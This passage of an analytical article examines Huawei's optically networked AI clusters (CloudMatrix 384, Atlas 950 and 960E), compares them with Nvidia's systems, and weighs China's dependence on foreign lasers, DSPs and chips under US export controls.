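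The effect on Nvidia depends on how officials calculate the 80% target. If they count power equipment and networking, which China can largely supply itself, a data centre could still use a fair number of foreign chips. A target for chips alone would be much stricter. Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, says that Chinese chips would power most of the network, which suggests that the target covers chips alone. The plan was still a draft in June 2026.

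Private companies face a different limit, because they need Beijing's permission to import Nvidia's H200. Washington has also made it harder for them to rent American chips abroad. Alibaba warned in November that the new US rule on remote access could affect some of its data-centre expansion outside China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Beijing is restricting imports even though Chinese suppliers cannot meet demand. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei, which in July was planning to enter the South Korean market, has postponed selling its AI chips worldwide. Beijing therefore seems more willing to accept a shortage of accelerators than Washington is to accept a shortage of transceivers.

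The restrictions give Chinese chip designers a protected market. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that one designer, Iluvatar CoreX, has published results in which its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected measures. A company can choose measures that suit its chip, so the results do not show that the Tiangai is better overall. DIGITIMES adds that Chinese designers are also trying to narrow the gap with Nvidia through software and by combining chips into larger systems.

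### How a network makes up for weaker chips

If one chip has a third of the computing power of another, a buyer can try using three times as many. But the chips must exchange results, and on a slow network they spend much of their time waiting. A faster network lets the buyer keep adding chips while wasting less of their computing power.

Many current AI models depend heavily on these exchanges. In DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, many layers each contain 256 specialised parts called experts, and each of these layers sends every piece of text to eight of its experts. If the experts are on different chips, the text must travel to those chips and the results must return. In ordinary clusters, links between servers are much slower than those inside a server, so engineers try to keep this traffic within one server.

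Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, removes most of that difference. According to Huawei's technical paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the system connects 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 ordinary processors. Twelve racks hold the processors and accelerators, and another four hold switches. An accelerator loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with another server instead of its own.

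Nvidia had considered a similar approach, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an independent analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025). In 2022 it announced a system that joined 256 H100 accelerators with optical links, but never put it into production because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia chose copper instead, which limited its next design to one rack.

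The table compares CloudMatrix with that design, the GB200 NVL72. Most of the figures come from Patel and colleagues, but the 180-petaflop figure for Nvidia's rack comes from TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Computing power (16-bit) | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
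| Computing power per accelerator | 0.8 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times Nvidia's | – |
| Power use | 4.1 times Nvidia's | – |
| Optical modules | 6,912 | None inside the rack, and about 250 for its share of a large cluster |

Huawei's system has two-thirds more computing power than Nvidia's but uses 2.5 times as much electricity per calculation. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3 times, but the power and performance figures in the table support the higher number.

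CloudMatrix probably draws around 600 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis's estimate for a cluster of GB300s, Nvidia's successor to the GB200, works out to about 157 kilowatts per 72 accelerators. Multiplying that by 4.1 gives about 640 kilowatts, which is probably a little high because the GB200 uses less power than the GB300.

Patel and colleagues do not think electricity is a serious limit for Huawei. Since about 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has, so its data centres can use less efficient chips.

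CloudMatrix uses an estimated 18 modules per accelerator, compared with three and a half in the large Nvidia cluster described earlier. Huawei's paper does not give a module count, but its network design supports this independent estimate, which implies 6,912 modules in total. The 48 servers have 5,376 links to the racks of switches. If each 400G module carries two links, with a module at each end, those links need 5,376 modules. The remaining 1,536 would be enough for four per accelerator on the network that joins one CloudMatrix to another.

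With so many links, failures are common. If each pair of modules lasted five years on average, as SemiAnalysis assumed for links in an Nvidia cluster, one CloudMatrix would have about two link failures a day.

### What the system achieved

Huawei tested CloudMatrix by running DeepSeek-R1. Each accelerator produced 1,943 tokens (short pieces of text) per second when generating answers, while DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 on each of its Nvidia H800s. The network was fast enough to spread the model over 160 accelerators, so Huawei could give each of the model's experts its own processor die.

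The result shows that optical links can make Chinese chips competitive with some of Nvidia's. But the H800 is a restricted version of the H100 and much weaker than the Blackwell chips in the GB200. Huawei also tuned its software for this test, and output fell to 538 tokens per second when answers had to reach each user about three times as fast.

CloudMatrix relied on foreign-made dies and memory. Patel and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the dies in every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, the research firm TechInsights and others had obtained. Huawei got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Most of Huawei's high-bandwidth memory came from Samsung.

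### Huawei's newer systems

Huawei (2025) says it had shipped more than 300 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems by September 2025. A year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), customers had installed more than 1,000 systems based on the Ascend 910C. If all of them were the size of CloudMatrix, they would have about as much computing power as 120,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators, a number that one very large American cluster can have.

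The next system, the Atlas 950, joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950 accelerators. In *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, Uko (2026) reports Huawei's claim that one version of the chip runs AI models almost three times as fast as Nvidia's H20, though the H20 is a weakened chip and therefore easier to beat. Huawei plans to launch a cloud service using Ascend 950 clusters on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Huawei can therefore rent chips to foreign customers through its own cloud while it delays selling them abroad.

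In September 2026 Huawei announced the Atlas 960E, which uses near-packaged optics. This design puts the optical parts on the circuit board close to the processor, instead of in a plug-in module or in the same package as the chip. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 near-packaged optical engines replace 48,000 800G modules and save more than 550 kilowatts.

TechNode reports that the engines replace 40,000 modules, but Huawei's figure of 48,000 fits its other claims better. The engines carry 7.2 terabits per second each and 39,600 in total, close to the 38,400 that 48,000 modules at 800G would carry. The power saving is also plausible, because it comes to about 11.5 watts per module, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of what an operator saves by replacing an 800G module with co-packaged optics.

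| System | Accelerators | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 Ascend 910Cs | Over 1,000 systems with this chip installed |
| Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 Ascend 950s | In commercial use |
| Atlas 960E | Up to 4,096 Ascend 960s | Announced, with the first chips due in early 2027 |

The Atlas 960E's chips still lag behind Nvidia's. The system performs 8 million trillion 8-bit calculations per second, or just under 2,000 trillion per chip, which is about the same as Nvidia's older H200.

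Huawei also advertises clusters of up to a million accelerators, and it first announced a design of that size in September 2025. A network that can connect a million chips does not show that Huawei can make that many. One such cluster could use up most or all of a year's output.

China also depends on Nvidia's software. Engineers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA for many years, and moving them to other software takes work. Huawei has opened its alternative, CANN, to outside programmers. They now make up 61% of its developers, according to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). But Chinese companies still often train AI models on American chips, according to analysts cited in AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

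### Lasers, signal processors and silicon photonics

Chinese module makers have a reasonable chance of replacing foreign lasers, but replacing foreign digital signal processors (DSPs) is much harder. Caixin Global reports that Yuanjie, a Chinese optical chip maker, is closing the gap with foreign suppliers, with help from Innolight's investments. Even if Beijing meets its 45% target for 200G electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs) in 2028, China will still import more than half of them.

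Silicon photonics could reduce the need for these imports, because it uses the continuous-wave lasers that Chinese companies already make well.

DSPs are harder because they are advanced electronic chips, which would have to compete with Huawei's accelerators for SMIC's best production lines.

Huawei has partly avoided the problem by using optical modules without a DSP. CloudMatrix uses linear pluggable optics, which leave the signal processing to the chips at each end of the link. This is easier for Huawei than for most companies because it designs the accelerators, switches and network together. Innolight's American customers mostly buy faster modules that contain DSPs from Broadcom or Marvell.

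This makes a US ban on DSP sales less useful against Chinese AI, because clusters with linear optics could keep growing.

| Part | China's position | Way to reduce the need for imports |
|---|---|---|
| 200G EMLs | Improving, but mostly imported | Silicon photonics |
| Continuous-wave lasers | Already competitive | Not needed |
| DSPs | Far behind | Linear optics, at least at 400G |
| Silicon photonics chips | Can use older chipmaking tools | Not needed for tools, but makers need experience |

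China is also replacing some foreign chipmaking equipment. Xinhua says Chinese tools made up 55% of the value of equipment bought for new production lines by the end of 2025. That figure probably overstates progress on advanced chips, since many new Chinese factories make older types of chip. China still cannot obtain the most advanced lithography machines.

### Could light get round the controls on chipmaking tools?

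Some Chinese scholars have argued that optics could make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines less important. *Controlling Light*, an analysis of events up to 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the economist Chen Wenling, who said photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". The president of Sintone, a Beijing company, said China could make such chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography.

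Optical links carry data between electronic chips, and they can make older chips more useful when slow data transfer is limiting a system. Optical processors use light to do some of the calculations.

CSIS describes two systems from Lightelligence, an American company with Chinese funding. The first, the Hummingbird accelerator, connects electronic chips with optical links. TSMC makes those chips with a 28-nanometre process, which Chinese factories can also manage. The second calculates with light, and the company said it was 25 to 100 times as fast as a leading Nvidia chip on certain tasks.

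Researchers at Tsinghua University reported an even larger gain. Their experimental chip, which combines electronics and light, was 3,000 times as fast as a top graphics chip on some image-recognition tasks. SMIC reportedly made it with a decades-old 180-nanometre process.

These results provide little evidence of how well optical processors would handle general AI computing. Optical processors mainly do matrix multiplication, which accounts for over 90% of the operations when a neural network runs. The remaining work still needs electronic chips, and engineers would have to write new software for the combined system. CSIS concluded that optical computers could be years or even decades away. American companies are also investing in silicon photonics, so China could lose a race to build optical computers.

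Huawei's plans support this caution. It has used optical links on a large scale, consistent with the argument, but its announced chips through 2029 are still the electronic Ascend line, so it still needs SMIC's best factories and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Optical links have reduced the harm that tool controls do to Chinese AI, but have not let China avoid them.

### How much of the compute gap can optics close?

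Huawei estimates that better networking could let AI clusters use much more of their computing power. Its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September that chips in clusters of conventional servers spend over 40% of training time communicating, Caijing reports. In a Huawei simulation, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators used 2.75 times as much of its computing power when built from groups of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers.

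That result looks optimistic. If communication took exactly 40% of the time, eliminating it would make the cluster only 1.67 times as productive. For the cluster to become 2.75 times as productive, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time, unless the new design also saved time in other ways. The comparison with eight-chip servers also favors the new design, because Nvidia now joins 72 accelerators in a rack.

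Better networking would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, even on the optimistic estimate. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. If better networking made Huawei's chips 2.75 times as productive and did nothing for Nvidia's, Nvidia would still have about nine times as much useful computing power. If the gain were 1.67 times, Nvidia would have 15 times as much.

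Optics matter more for individual projects than for China's total computing power. A Chinese company with enough chips can use good optical connections to train a large model across them, even if China has far fewer chips overall. But the company then has fewer chips left for other models and for serving customers.

### Would an American ban help Chinese clusters?

A US ban on Chinese transceivers could leave Innolight and Eoptolink with modules to sell at home, but Chinese clusters would not need most of them. Chinese companies that export to North America can make about 42 million modules a year. A million Huawei accelerators, which is towards the upper end of estimates for a year's output, would need 18 million modules in CloudMatrix systems. Huawei's newer design needs far fewer plug-in modules because it uses near-packaged optics.

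Many of the modules would also be too fast for Chinese cloud companies, which mostly use 100G and 400G modules, according to Counterpoint Research. Lower prices would encourage Chinese operators to redesign their networks for the faster modules, and they could do it. But there is little sign that a lack of modules is holding them back, and their main shortage is of accelerators.

The lost revenue would matter more, because Innolight's American sales help pay for research, new factories and investments in companies such as Yuanjie. Innolight would also lose the chance to develop new modules with the companies that build the largest AI clusters.

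Innolight would have time to adjust to a ban on new models, because the ban would reduce its sales gradually. Its Hong Kong share sale also raised HK$53.4 billion, according to Caixin Global. That is roughly what the company earns from American customers in a year. If American companies bought more from Coherent and Fabrinet, buyers in other countries might turn to Innolight.

A ban would therefore probably slow Chinese optical research more than it would speed up Chinese AI. Beijing could respond by funding the research, especially on DSPs. It might do so even without a ban, to protect Innolight from an American cutoff.
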